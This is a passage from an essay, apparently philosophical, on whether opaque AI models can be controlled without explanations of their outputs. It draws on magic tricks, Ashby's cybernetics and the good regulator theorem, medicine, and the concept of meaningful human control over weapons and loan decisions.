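so she has an 18% chance of at least one failure. Even the 0.999 is uncertain. A box that failed once in every 200 attempts, on average, would still have about a 4% chance of failing no more than once in 1,000 trials. Iris can also make promises that depend on her and not on the box. She can have a second trick ready, or refund the tickets if the box produces the wrong card.

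Iris cannot promise that the box will find tonight's card, and she does not know what caused the one failure. Her trials rule out some explanations. If the box always failed on the seven of clubs, and people chose all 52 cards equally often, she would have seen about 19 failures. But it might always fail when the spectator wears a magnetic bracelet, and perhaps only one person in the trials wore one. A rival who discovered this could ruin every show. She also cannot say whether the box will work with a new brand of cards or in a damp theatre.

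If the aunt had known the method, she could have answered some of these questions without a trial. If the box had worked by detecting tiny differences in the thickness of the cards, for example, she would have known that a new deck might make it fail. A large part of what an explanation adds to a good record is showing which changes in circumstances matter. Knowing the method would not have given her complete control, though, because a gear can break even in a box that its maker understands perfectly.

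Developers have some advantages over Iris, since they can copy the box and run it as often as they like on exactly the same card. But they did not design its gears. Training is more like making small adjustments to thousands of gears, keeping the changes that help the box find more cards, and stopping when it finds nearly all of them. If Iris's aunt had built the box this way, she might have understood it no better than Iris does.

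Iris has one advantage over the bank, which is that everyone in the theatre can see at once whether the card is right. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (2023), distinguish outputs people can verify themselves, such as a face a computer has matched to a photograph, from outputs nobody can verify at the time, such as the chance that a borrower will repay. They are concerned with the second kind. The bank did not lend Dana the money, so it will never learn whether she would have repaid it. Iris knows her box's success rate on every kind of card she has tried, but the bank has no such record for the people it turns away.

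### What magicians know about their own tricks

The comparison with conjuring also assumes that magicians understand why their tricks work. Some psychologists have even suggested that years of performing give magicians special insight into the human mind. Kuhn, Pailhes and Cole (2025) tested and rejected this idea in *Expertise in magicians*.

Earlier experiments studied forcing, in which a magician steers a spectator's choice, or its result, while the spectator feels free. In one technique, the magician puts a card where people are likely to choose it, and magicians predicted the technique's success rate remarkably well. They did worse with another, the Criss Cross force. The delay between the secret move and the spectator taking the card made no difference to the force's success in the experiment, though magicians had thought it mattered most.

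Kuhn and colleagues surveyed 197 magicians, who had been performing for 26.5 years on average, and asked them to imagine a trick in which the magician reveals a number that a spectator is thinking of. In the easiest version the number lies between 1 and 4, and in the hardest it can be any number. The magicians expected spectators to be far more impressed by the harder versions. But in an earlier experiment, people who watched videos of the trick gave all the versions similar ratings. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the spectators never thought the magician was guessing, so the odds of a lucky guess did not matter to them. The comparison is imperfect because the magicians judged an imagined trick and the spectators a filmed one, but the two sets of ratings had very different patterns.

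The survey also suggests how such mistakes survive. Magicians mostly judge their performances by watching the audience and rarely use questionnaires, so they can tell from the applause that a trick worked but not why.

Wincza and Kuhn (2025), in *Challenging Magicians' Intuitive Insights*, performed two card tricks live for 134 people, most of them students. In one, participants freely picked a card from a deck or freely named one. They rated picking as freer, at an average of 90.9 out of 100 compared with 78.0 for naming, although magicians generally believe that naming a card feels freer. In the other trick, a card changed into a different one, either in a spectator's hands or under a box. Participants found the change no more impossible in the hands than under the box, although most of the 201 magicians whom Wincza and Kuhn surveyed thought that magic in the hands was more impressive.

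These magicians knew their methods, including where each card was, but were wrong about their audiences. Their position therefore differs from that of developers, who may not know the method at all. Still, the findings show that a person can produce a result reliably for decades while holding a false belief about its cause. The false belief does little harm until the person changes something. A magician who thinks the delay makes the Criss Cross force work may keep the delay and change whatever actually makes it work.

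Audiences also come up with explanations. Weizenbaum noticed that people made sense of ELIZA's replies by crediting the program with knowledge and reasoning ability it lacked. People's satisfaction with an explanation is poor evidence that it is faithful.

### Guessing the method from the audience

Experts might do better. On the American television show *Penn & Teller: Fool Us*, magicians perform for the conjurors Penn Jillette and Teller, who try to work out how each trick was done. Ravi P reports in *Penn & Teller in a box* that 77 of the 298 magicians in the first six seasons fooled them, so the pair explained 74% of the tricks. The 77 include tricks they worked out only in part.

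Ravi P treats the show as a model for "explainable AI", the attempt to build systems that give reasons for their outputs, and draws several lessons from it. Penn and Teller replay the trick in their minds. They combine what each noticed, which helped with a very fast card routine in which each had missed different parts. They also admit when they are unsure. Above all, they know a huge number of existing tricks. When Eric Mead performed a version of a classic trick with coins and a cylinder, they recognised the original but could not explain everything Mead had added. Harry Keaton's trick was entirely new to them. The show's presenter felt what she thought was a sponge inside a box, and Keaton then revealed a rock. They told Keaton they could not explain it because "you invented the damn thing".

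According to Ravi P, a panel of every magician who ever lived would almost never be fooled. Keaton's trick is a reason to doubt this, because knowing more methods does not help with one that nobody has used before. The same problem could arise with a model. Experts guessing why it refused Dana will think of the reasons loan officers give, such as high debts or a low income. If training has produced a procedure unlike anything a loan officer does, all their guesses may be wrong.

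Penn and Teller can also check their explanation with the magician, who knows the method. Researchers with an opaque model may have nobody to ask. Without someone like the magician, experts could not count how often they explained a model's outputs correctly, so the 74% figure is a poor guide to how often they would succeed.

A guess can also fit everything the audience sees and still be wrong. Dennett gives the example of déjà vu. The brain might receive two signals, one slightly late, and recognise the late one as a repeat. Or it might receive a single signal, and whatever detects familiarity might raise a false alarm. The feeling would be the same in both cases, so researchers would have to examine the brain to tell them apart. Researchers who study a model at least have full access to its weights, while Penn and Teller would not get comparable access to a rival's trick.

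### The Tuned Deck

All these attempts at explanation assume that there is one method to find. A card trick by the American magician Ralph Hull shows how that assumption can mislead experts. *How does the trick work?* (Andrew's Psychology Archive, 2020) traces the story to John Northern Hilliard's 1938 book on card magic. In the trick, which Hull called the Tuned Deck, he asked someone to pick a card and return it to the deck, and then he found it. His fellow professionals could easily do tricks like this, but they could not work out how he did it, even though he repeated it for them many times.

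Mind Hacks' *Dennett on magic and misdirection* (2008) quotes Dennett's account of the solution, which is that Hull had no single method. He used several that his audience already knew. When they began to test for one, he switched to another or went back to one they thought they had ruled out. He hid this with the word "the" in "the Tuned Deck", which led his audience to look for a single secret.

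Dennett suspected that the supposed deep problem of consciousness might be just the ordinary problems about how the brain works, taken together, but he admitted that he could not prove it. The lesson for models does not depend on whether he was right. Someone who asks for *the* reason the bank's model refuses people may be making the same mistake as Hull's audience, because the model may refuse one applicant for high debts and another for living in the wrong district.

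In Hull's case, each single performance did have one method. With a model, even a single output may have no single rationale. Suppose, to take an invented example, that one part of the network produces a risk of 0.31 from Dana's debts, another part independently produces 0.31 from her district, and the final estimate is the larger of the two:

f(x) = max(a, b), with a = 0.31 and b = 0.31.

A small ReLU network can calculate this, because max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b). Suppose also that a would be 0.12 with low debts, and b would be 0.12 in a better district. An engineer lowers Dana's debts, runs the model again, still gets 0.31, and concludes that her debts do not matter. The engineer then restores the debts, changes the district, gets 0.31 again, and rules out the district too. The estimate falls to 0.12 only when the engineer changes both.

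The tests mislead in the same way as Hull's performances did, although nobody designed this network to fool the engineer. The obvious solution is to test combinations, but the 20 details on the application form make 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of all sizes. Once the engineer has found the right pair, the faithful explanation is that either Dana's debts or her district would have been enough for a refusal. A letter that named only her debts would mislead her, since she might pay them off, reapply and be refused again.

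### Who benefits from the mystery

Campolo and Crawford's main charge is that talk of magic protects the people who build these systems. If nobody can understand a system, its makers can respond to any harm by asking "how could we have known?" Their strongest example is a 2018 study in which Stanford researchers Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski used a neural network to predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces. They reported that it was right for 81% of men and 71% of women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges. Wang and Kosinski had difficulty explaining the result, and suggested that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive.

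Campolo and Crawford point to the parts of the study that were not mysterious. The photographs came from a dating website. The researchers used only white faces and allowed for only two genders and two orientations. People made each of these choices and could have given reasons for them. They also decided to do the study despite the danger to anyone living where homosexuality is illegal. Talk of superhuman perception draws attention away from these decisions.

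The charge is plausible, but the evidence for it consists of quotations and case studies. Campolo and Crawford do not show that a court or regulator ever excused a company because its product seemed magical. It may also be true that nobody can explain an output, and if so, an honest developer should say so. This becomes an excuse only when someone infers that nobody is responsible.

That inference fails for Iris too. If her box injured a spectator's hand, she could truthfully say that she did not know how it worked, but she already knew she didn't understand it when she decided to use it on stage. The law also often expects public officials to give reasons for their decisions. Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that it is always morally objectionable to some degree for an agency to rely on a prediction that nobody can explain, although they allow that greater accuracy or efficiency may sometimes justify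 it. The software firm and the bank may be unable to say why Dana's estimate was 0.31, but they can still say who chose the training examples, why the cut-off is 0.25, and whether anyone tried a simpler model first.

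## Can one control a system without knowing how it works?

Premise 2 is that nobody can ensure acceptable outputs from a model without knowing why the model produces them. Everyday experience seems to contradict this. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) gives the example of a child who learns to open a door by turning the handle, without ever seeing the mechanism that moves the latch. A thermostat, an even simpler case, keeps a room warm without any information about the walls, the windows or the people inside.

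### What feedback requires

A basic thermostat measures the temperature, turns the heating on below 19°C and turns it off above 21°C. Engineers call this feedback because the result of each action informs the next.

Suppose it is 0°C outside, and the heater can add 1 degree every ten minutes. A room at 20°C loses 2% of the difference between the inside and outside temperatures, or 0.4 degrees, in the same time, so the heater keeps up. If someone opens a window and the loss doubles to 0.8 degrees, the same rule still works without anyone adjusting the thermostat. But if the loss rises to 6%, or 1.2 degrees, the room cools even with the heater always on, until it settles at 1/0.06, or about 16.7°C, where the heater just balances the loss. Feedback therefore works only if the response is strong enough to offset the disturbance.

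Feedback also needs visible errors. A thermostat hung above a radiator measures warm air while the rest of the room stays cold. The bank finds out when a borrower defaults, but not when it has turned away someone who would have repaid. Feedback can therefore help the bank avoid bad loans without ever correcting a refusal like Dana's.

Correction has to come in time, too. Suppose the water in a shower is 10 degrees too cold, and each minute the person under it turns the tap by exactly the error they feel. The pipe is long, so they feel water that left the tap a minute earlier. The errors at the tap, minute by minute, are then

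−10, −10, 0, +10, +10, 0, −10, −10, …

and the cycle never ends. Without the delay, one turn of the tap would have been enough. Correcting half the error each time would eventually settle the water, but that takes longer. The bank's delay is much worse. If a typical default comes 18 months after the loan, a bank with 100,000 applications a year will make another 150,000 decisions before it sees the effect of a change.

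Finally, the harm must be reversible. Ashby pointed out that a system can't return to some of its earlier states. Investigators who accidentally set off a new type of enemy mine, for example, can't restore it and try something else. Feedback corrects errors after they happen, so it doesn't help when an error can't be corrected. The bank can write off a bad loan, but if Dana loses a house because of the refusal, she won't get it back when the bank improves its model next year.

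Even when all these conditions hold, a controller that relies on errors can't be perfect. Ashby explained that the thermostat gets its information from changes in the temperature and would get none if it held the temperature exactly constant, so it has to allow small errors to prevent large ones.

A controller can do better by responding to the cause of an error before the error occurs. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, give the example of a cow. If its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes its muscles and liver produce more heat. But when researchers blew ice-cold air past the animal, the temperature in its brain rose without falling first, because nerves in the skin had already detected the cold. Control of this kind can in principle be perfect. To control its model this way, the bank would have to recognise which applications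 the model will get wrong and send them to a clerk. That is difficult if nobody knows what the model's mistakes have in common.

Small errors do little harm in a heated room, because 19.5°C is as acceptable as 20°C. The temperature also changes gradually, so it passes through 18°C on the way to 10°C, which gives warning of a larger error. A model can make a large error without making smaller ones first. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, and Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole. Feedback can keep the bank's default rate near 3%, but it can't ensure an acceptable estimate for every applicant, because someone has to receive a bad estimate before the correction begins.

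### Eight kinds of weather and two settings

Ashby worked out how many different responses a controller needs. Suppose there are eight kinds of weather, which would leave an unheated room at 13, 14, 15 and so on up to 20°C. A heater adds 4 degrees when it is on, and it must stay either on or off for the whole day. A caretaker who knows the day's weather wants the room to be the same temperature every day. The best plan is to turn the heater on for the four coldest kinds of weather.

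| Unheated temperature (°C) | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | on | on | on | on | off | off | off | off |
| Result (°C) | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |

The caretaker has reduced eight possible temperatures to four, and no plan can do better. With the heater off, each kind of weather gives a different temperature, and the same is true with the heater on. A given temperature can therefore occur in at most two kinds of weather, one with the heater off and one with it on, so eight kinds of weather need at least four temperatures. With four heater settings, the minimum would be two temperatures, and only with eight settings could the caretaker get the same temperature every day.

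This is the law of requisite variety. If V stands for the logarithm to base 2 of the number of possibilities, it becomes

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses),

which in this case is 3 − 1 = 2, and 2² = 4. The law assumes that, as long as the response stays the same, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Often they don't. Thick walls might make the first two kinds of weather feel the same indoors, and likewise the next two, and so on. The online encyclopaedia entry *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts a further term, K, for such buffering. If the walls merge the weather into four pairs, K is 1 and the minimum falls to two temperatures.

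Ashby also applied the law to dictators. It implied that Hitler's own power to regulate Germany was that of one man, although people commonly said his control was total. Ashby admitted that this implication still had to be tested.

Suppose the bank finds that its model overestimates the risk for nurses and underestimates it for estate agents. If the bank can only move the cut-off, any change that helps with one group makes things worse with the other, so it needs a separate response for each. It must also know which response to use, just as the caretaker in the example knew the weather and what the heater would do.

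### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's title suggests that a controller needs to know a great deal about how the system works. They use "model" to mean a representation of something, such as a street map, rather than a trained program. If every good controller had to contain a representation of the system it controls, that might support premise 2.

Let S be the state of the system, R the controller's response, and Z the outcome that S and R produce together. Conant and Ashby call a controller optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure this by the entropy

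H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of the outcome z. Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs. The theorem states that the simplest optimal controller always gives the same response to the same state, so that R = h(S) for some function h.

Suppose a controller with several heater settings sometimes produces 19°C on a 15-degree day and sometimes 20°C. If 20°C is the more common result over the year, choosing it every time on such days makes the distribution of results more uneven, which lowers the entropy. (With only two results, moving from a 50–50 split to 60–40 reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.97.) A controller that mixes results in this way is therefore not optimal. If two settings give the same result, alternating between them does not lower the entropy, so the simplest version uses only one.

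The proof is sound under its assumptions, but it shows much less than the paper's title suggests. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth writes that the paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" of any mathematics paper he has seen. Conant and Ashby allow that other controllers may be just as good without being models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. "Good" means only that the outcome is predictable, so a heater that keeps a room at a steady 35°C counts as a perfect regulator. The function h is also a very minimal representation. Wentworth notes that a controller could copy the system's state as its response and still qualify as a model. Even a controller that did the same thing every day would qualify, if that were optimal, because a constant is a function. Wentworth adds that the proof assumes the controller can observe the system's state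 perfectly.

Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, concludes that the theorem provides no evidence that a controller needs an internal model, since its definition of an internal model also covers systems that don't use one. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, consider the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings. They also point out that a program could predict every position in a game of tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and that it would be unhelpful to say this program had a model of the game.

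Wentworth identifies conditions under which a controller must store a representation. A caretaker, for example, might read a detailed weather report in the morning and learn only in the afternoon whether the hall will host a concert, a wedding or an exhibition of ice sculptures. The caretaker wants to make the best decision in each case but has to write down as little as possible. If the possible events are varied enough, any difference in the likely weather will matter to at least one of them, so the shortest adequate note contains exactly the report's information about how likely each kind of weather is. That note still doesn't describe the physics that produces the weather.

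Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a different theorem that applies to every good regulator. They call a controller a good regulator if the set of acceptable combined states of the controller and its surroundings contains a non-empty subset that the combined system never leaves once inside. An observer can then assign each controller state a "belief", which consists of the conditions in the surroundings that go with that state in the subset. For a thermostat, "heating on" might correspond to the belief that the room is between 18 and 21°C, and "heating off" to the belief that it is between 19 and 22°C. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently as new measurements arrive.

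On this account, every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model, but the observer supplies the interpretation, and the model may be trivial. For example, a doorstop holds a door open without changing state. The theorem lets an observer interpret it as having one permanent belief, that the door is in an acceptable position. Virgo and colleagues contrast this with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They also reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must always begin by building a model.

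### Behaviour or mechanism?

None of these theorems requires a controller to represent how the system it controls works. Conant and Ashby's function h links a 15-degree day to a heater setting but doesn't describe how heat escapes through the walls. In Ashby's earlier discussion of sealed boxes, an experimenter moves levers, reads dials and records what happens, and can learn nothing about the box beyond what that record contains. If the record covers every input, and the box always responds to each input in the same way, the experimenter can control the box as well as its designer could, without knowing how it works.

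No such record is possible for a language model, because there are far too many prompts to try. Ensuring acceptable outputs for all of them requires a reason to expect that untried prompts will produce results like those of the tried ones. Knowing the mechanism can provide that reason. Someone who knows that the heater adds 4 degrees in any weather doesn't have to test it on every kind of day. For a small network, a mathematical proof can also provide such a reason, without explaining why the network produces its outputs.

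A record is also limited by what its keeper thought to include. Ashby describes a chemist whose experiment gives inconsistent results until the chemist accounts for traces of chloride. The 2020 essay *All Boxes Are Black* takes up the view of philosopher and engineer Ranulph Glanville that any description of a sealed box belongs to the observer who made it. The essay adds that such a description may have worked well so far and still fail in the future, or fail to convince an observer who knows more.

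Premise 2 is therefore too strong. A controller needs good grounds for predicting how the model will respond to untried inputs, and knowing why it produces its outputs is only one way to get them. Revising premise 2 to say this also weakens its link to premise 3, because someone who doesn't know why a model produces its outputs may still be able to predict its behaviour. The argument can still reach its conclusion about today's large models, but its defender now also has to show that people lack other good grounds for predicting what those models will do.

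### Drugs that nobody could explain

Medicine provides the most familiar examples of control without explanation. Modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, works by an unknown mechanism, according to its leaflet. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone could explain how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades without being sure why it works. Doctors rely on trials that compare patients given a drug with another group.

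Medical history also shows that a wrong explanation can do more harm than none. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients because they believed this would keep the cancer from returning. Trials later showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying at higher rates than those who weren't. Someone who insists on an explanation before using a drug or a model may trust a plausible story over good evidence.

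*All Boxes Are Black* recounts a dilemma that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, posed. A cancer patient must choose between a machine surgeon that cures 90% of patients but can't explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80%. Hinton asked whether the machine should be illegal. Peter Wang, the head of a software company, replied that people already make this kind of trade-off whenever they take a pill.

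The patient has good reason to choose the machine if it offers a better chance of a cure, provided the figures apply to patients like them. But a better chance of a cure doesn't give anyone complete control, and neither does a drug's success in a trial. Some patients react badly to aspirin, and doctors don't claim they can prevent every reaction. The comparison with drugs supports using a model that nobody can explain, but it doesn't show that anyone can ensure an acceptable output every time.

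Drugs also satisfy the conditions for feedback better than many models do. A doctor can often see whether a patient is improving, start with a small dose, and stop if something goes wrong. An aspirin tablet made next year will contain the same substance as one made today, whereas a firm may retrain its model every month. The firm could avoid this difference by keeping the weights fixed, but it can't do much about people who try to defeat the model, a problem that doctors prescribing aspirin don't face. A fraudster, for example, can keep changing an application until the model approves it.

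Some writers call the use of unexplained results "intellectual debt", since people enjoy the benefit now and leave the explanation for later. The debt can be worth taking on. Aspirin relieved a great deal of pain before anyone could explain how it worked. The danger grows when many such results interact. Ten drugs can be combined in 45 pairs, and a hundred drugs in 4,950, not counting combinations of three or more. Doctors discover many harmful combinations only after patients have taken them. Models can also interact when one model's outputs become another's inputs, and the firms that own them may not know that their systems are connected.

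A case from 2011 shows how quickly interactions can go wrong. The biologist Michael Eisen learned that two sellers on Amazon were asking more than $1.7 million and $2.1 million for an ordinary used textbook about flies. One seller's program apparently set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the second seller's program set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by

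0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268.

At that rate, a $50 book passes $1.7 million after 44 rounds. Neither program was hard to explain, though critics of unexplained systems use this story as a warning. Each seller could have understood their own rule perfectly and still not have foreseen the result, because the price also depended on the other seller's rule. Explaining each model separately would not prevent such failures.

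### Loan officers, horses and the double standard

People also direct other people without being able to look inside their heads. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence that human decisions are often far from transparent, and they worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill sets out their reasoning as two premises, that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers and that, if they are, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken.

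Similarly, the bank's manager directs loan officers without studying their brains, and a rider directs a horse without knowing any neuroscience. If that counts as control, it seems unfair to deny that the bank controls its model.

But the manager knows a great deal about loan officers without knowing how their brain cells work. The manager has a similar mind, so can guess that an officer will be less careful at the end of a long day or kinder to a friend's son. An officer who is told not to hold a foreign name against anyone will usually understand that this covers foreign accents too. The officer also wants to keep the job. Riders share less with their horses, but people have bred and trained horses for thousands of years and know what tends to frighten them. Nobody has comparable experience with a model that a firm finished training last month.

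The reasons people give can also affect what they do next. Peters argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that people who explain a decision often then adjust their thoughts and actions to fit the explanation. If an officer tells Dana that the bank refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income, the officer is under some pressure to treat the next applicant the same way. Peters holds that explanation systems for AI lack this feature. If a program writes Dana a letter citing her debts, the letter doesn't change the model's weights, and the model may treat the next applicant quite differently. This is a strong reply to the charge of a double standard, because the officer's reasons give the manager a way to influence future decisions that the bank doesn't have with its model. The reply is weaker for language models, because their earlier answers stay in the conversation and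 can influence later ones, although that influence normally ends with the conversation.

A bank that replaces its officers with one model may also be more exposed to a single fault, even if it makes fewer mistakes on average. Suppose 200 officers share the bank's 100,000 applications equally, and one of them is prejudiced against people from Dana's district. That officer handles only 500 applications, and colleagues may notice that the decisions look odd. If the model has the same bias, it affects every applicant from the district, and the bank has no other decisions to compare with the model's.

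In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh argue for a double standard, at least in certain situations. For high-risk decisions, *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) opposes uses of AI that largely replace human decision-making, but it accepts help from opaque systems as long as someone can still explain the decision. Neither position depends on people being transparent. No manager has complete control of a loan officer, so even if Zerilli and colleagues are right that models are no worse than people, this can't show that anyone has complete control of a model.

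### "It works!"

Weinberger (2023) makes the most radical attack on premise 2, in *A Plea for Inexplicability*. He believes that explanations have served two purposes in Western culture. Knowing how something works helps people to manipulate it, and being able to explain the world makes people feel entitled to rule it. When someone says of a model "We don't know how it works", Weinberger thinks the important part is the admission that it works. He suggests that a model sometimes works because it has picked up patterns in a world that is itself too complicated to explain.

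He supports this with examples of ordinary chance events. Nobody can explain why these particular people shared a pedestrian crossing this morning, although each person's presence had a cause. Even the time a coin takes to fall from the Leaning Tower of Pisa depends slightly on nearby pigeons and distant stars. An explanation is a tool that needs to be accurate enough for a particular task, and for many events nobody needs one.

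Weinberger is right that people can influence a system without being able to explain it. Engineers can change one detail of an application to find out whether the model is biased in a certain way, without knowing where the bias came from. They can also adjust the training settings until the results are fairer, without knowing exactly why the adjustment helped. The bank could already do both. But changing one detail at a time can miss a bias, as it could with Dana's debts and district, and a setting that makes the results fairer for this year's applicants may not do so for next year's.

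Someone also has to check the claim that a model works. A model that sorts medical images by irrelevant marks works until a hospital changes its scanner. Its success comes from an accident in the data, not from deep complexity in the world. Weinberger grants that some things are unexplained only because nobody has found the explanation yet, and he supports research into making models easier to interpret.

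Weinberger also thinks that people should ask for explanations only where they are possible, as with a toilet that won't flush but not with every sparrow that falls. Dana's refusal is more like the toilet, because a firm built the model, a bank chose to use it, and either of them could replace it with something simpler. Weinberger hopes that people will become less arrogant about mastering nature, but that is no reason for the bank to be less answerable to its customers.

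## What is meaningful human control, and does it require explanations?

An airline has to answer for a crash even though it could not have guaranteed a safe landing. So an organization can be answerable for a system without having complete control over it, but it must have some control. *Meaningful human control* is a standard meant to define how much it needs. Campaigners first proposed the standard for weapons, and others now apply it to cars, hospitals and banks.

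### A phrase from the debate on weapons

In March 2013 Lord Astor, a British defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control." The next month Article 36, a British organisation that tries to prevent harm from weapons, objected in *Killer Robots* (2013) that this promise was too vague. It was worried about machines that choose and attack targets by themselves. A minister could still claim that these were under human control, because a person would have set the limits of the mission. Two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had described a drone that reports targets to a supervisor, and written that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on its own sensor data. The ministry considered this legal, provided that the drone applied the laws of war properly.

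Article 36 wanted *meaningful* control over every individual attack, with at least three requirements:

- *Information.* The people responsible must know about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's effects, and why the system suggested a particular object as a target.
- *Action.* A person must do something to start the attack.
- *Accountability.* The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result.

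The first requirement includes an explanation of the system's output, so the original version of the standard does demand explanations. But Article 36 also mentioned weapons that already fire automatically, such as ships' defences against missiles. People who consider these lawful argue that the operator doesn't need a separate reason for each shot, because the operator understands how the sensor works and decides where and for how long to use it. This argument is plausible for a simple sensor in a place with few other objects, but much less plausible for a neural network in a city.

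UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, noted in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people had begun to use the phrase "meaningful human control" without the words "over individual attacks". It warned that some readers might then think of control over whole weapon systems and others of control over their critical functions. The same ambiguity matters at the bank, which could control its lending policy without anyone there ever looking at Dana's file. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) says the term has since spread to many other contexts, where it is supposed to describe the kind of control that prevents responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

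### Overruling a decision, or tracking and tracing

On one conception, described by the philosopher Scott Robbins (2019) in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, people have meaningful control if they can "accept, disregard, challenge, or overrule" each decision that a system makes. Robbins says people assume this conception when they demand explanations from AI, but he doesn't claim it is the best one. He adds that the explanation should go to the person who uses the system. A loan officer can judge whether a certain ratio of debt to income justifies a refusal, and Dana probably can't. But Dana may be the only person who knows that the bank has the wrong figure for her debts.

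Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from the objection that people can take part in a decision without having real control over it, as when someone presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. They turn to a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the mental process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose agoraphobia stops them from going outside to help an injured person doesn't meet the first condition, and someone acting under brainwashing doesn't meet the second. The paper treats a machine as part of the process through which people act, and derives two conditions for meaningful human control from the theory.

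They call the first condition *tracking*, after Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer sees Roger Federer serving for the match at Wimbledon, switches off the television, and concludes that he is this year's champion. Because of rain, the broadcaster was actually showing last year's final. Federer does go on to win this year's match, so the viewer's belief is true, and it seemed well founded. But the viewer doesn't *know* that he won, because the belief would have been the same if he had lost. Nozick's requirement, for a fact P, is that

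if P were false, the person would not believe P, and
if P were true, the person would believe P.

A weapon that looks for children near a target would have to register them if they were there and not if they weren't. It would also have to change its behaviour accordingly, because the condition covers people's moral reasons as well as facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a model that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. Its answers were right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

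The second condition is *tracing*. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, it must be possible to trace what a system does to at least one person who helped to design or use it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also realise that others may rightly hold them responsible.

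Neither condition mentions an explanation for each output. A model could track the right reasons even if nobody could say how, and a person can understand what a system can do without knowing how it works. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to reasons, so somebody needs evidence about how it would behave in circumstances that have not yet arisen. Opacity makes that evidence harder to get. Their standard is weaker than complete control, because they accept a "reasonable threshold" of reliability instead of requiring an acceptable output for every input.

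### A loan, a car and a weapon

At the bank, case-by-case control would mean a loan officer could see why the model put Dana's risk at 0.31 and reject the estimate if the reason was bad. The officer could also overrule the model without an explanation, by reading the file and forming an independent opinion. This would be a check, but the officer would be doing the work the bank bought the model to do. And if the officer's opinion differed from the model's estimate, the officer would not know whether the estimate was wrong or reflected something the officer had missed.

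Engineers could test whether the model tracks the bank's reasons by checking that the estimate falls when an applicant's finances improve and stays the same when only the district changes. If the estimate depends on the district alone, the model resembles the one that relied on snow. Tracing can fail even if everyone means well. Suppose the software firm knows that its training examples included very few nurses, but expects the bank to allow for that. The bank accepts responsibility for its loans, but believes that the firm has made the model accurate for everybody. Tracing then fails because nobody both understands the model's limits and feels answerable for its decisions.

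Case-by-case control is not feasible in a self-driving car. At 108 km/h a car travels 30 metres a second, so a driver who needs two seconds to understand a situation travels 60 metres before deciding anything. Robbins accepts that drivers may be unable to notice a problem in time to act. Tracking and tracing suit this case better. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would require the car to follow all the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but not one driver's personal interpretation of them. If the car can't deal safely with cyclists, the authorities could give such cars a separate lane, which would improve control without changing the software. Designers would also need evidence that drivers can do what the system requires of them, and drivers might need new training and licences.

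People disagree about whether a person must start every attack by an autonomous weapon. The lawyer Mark Roorda thinks this is unnecessary if commanders follow procedures like NATO's, which would restrict a weapon to circumstances where it will behave as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that the person in control need not be close to the attack in time or space, but they doubt that current procedures are enough, because a commander would have to understand so much. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would need to consider, including whether the weapon can obey the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with it. A regulation requiring a general to know all this wouldn't ensure that the general does.

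Suppose a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. Surprisingly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as meaningful human control, because the weapon does what the commander wants and everyone knows whom to blame. By the same reasoning, a bank that deliberately used its model to exclude Dana's district would have meaningful control over it. They accept that such control doesn't make a system good. But they also say that a system must respond to the *relevant* moral reasons, and they leave others to settle whose reasons are relevant. The weapon meets the standard if the relevant reasons are the commander's but not if they are the legislators', so a government that adopts the standard has to decide whose reasons are relevant.

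### Robbins's catch-22

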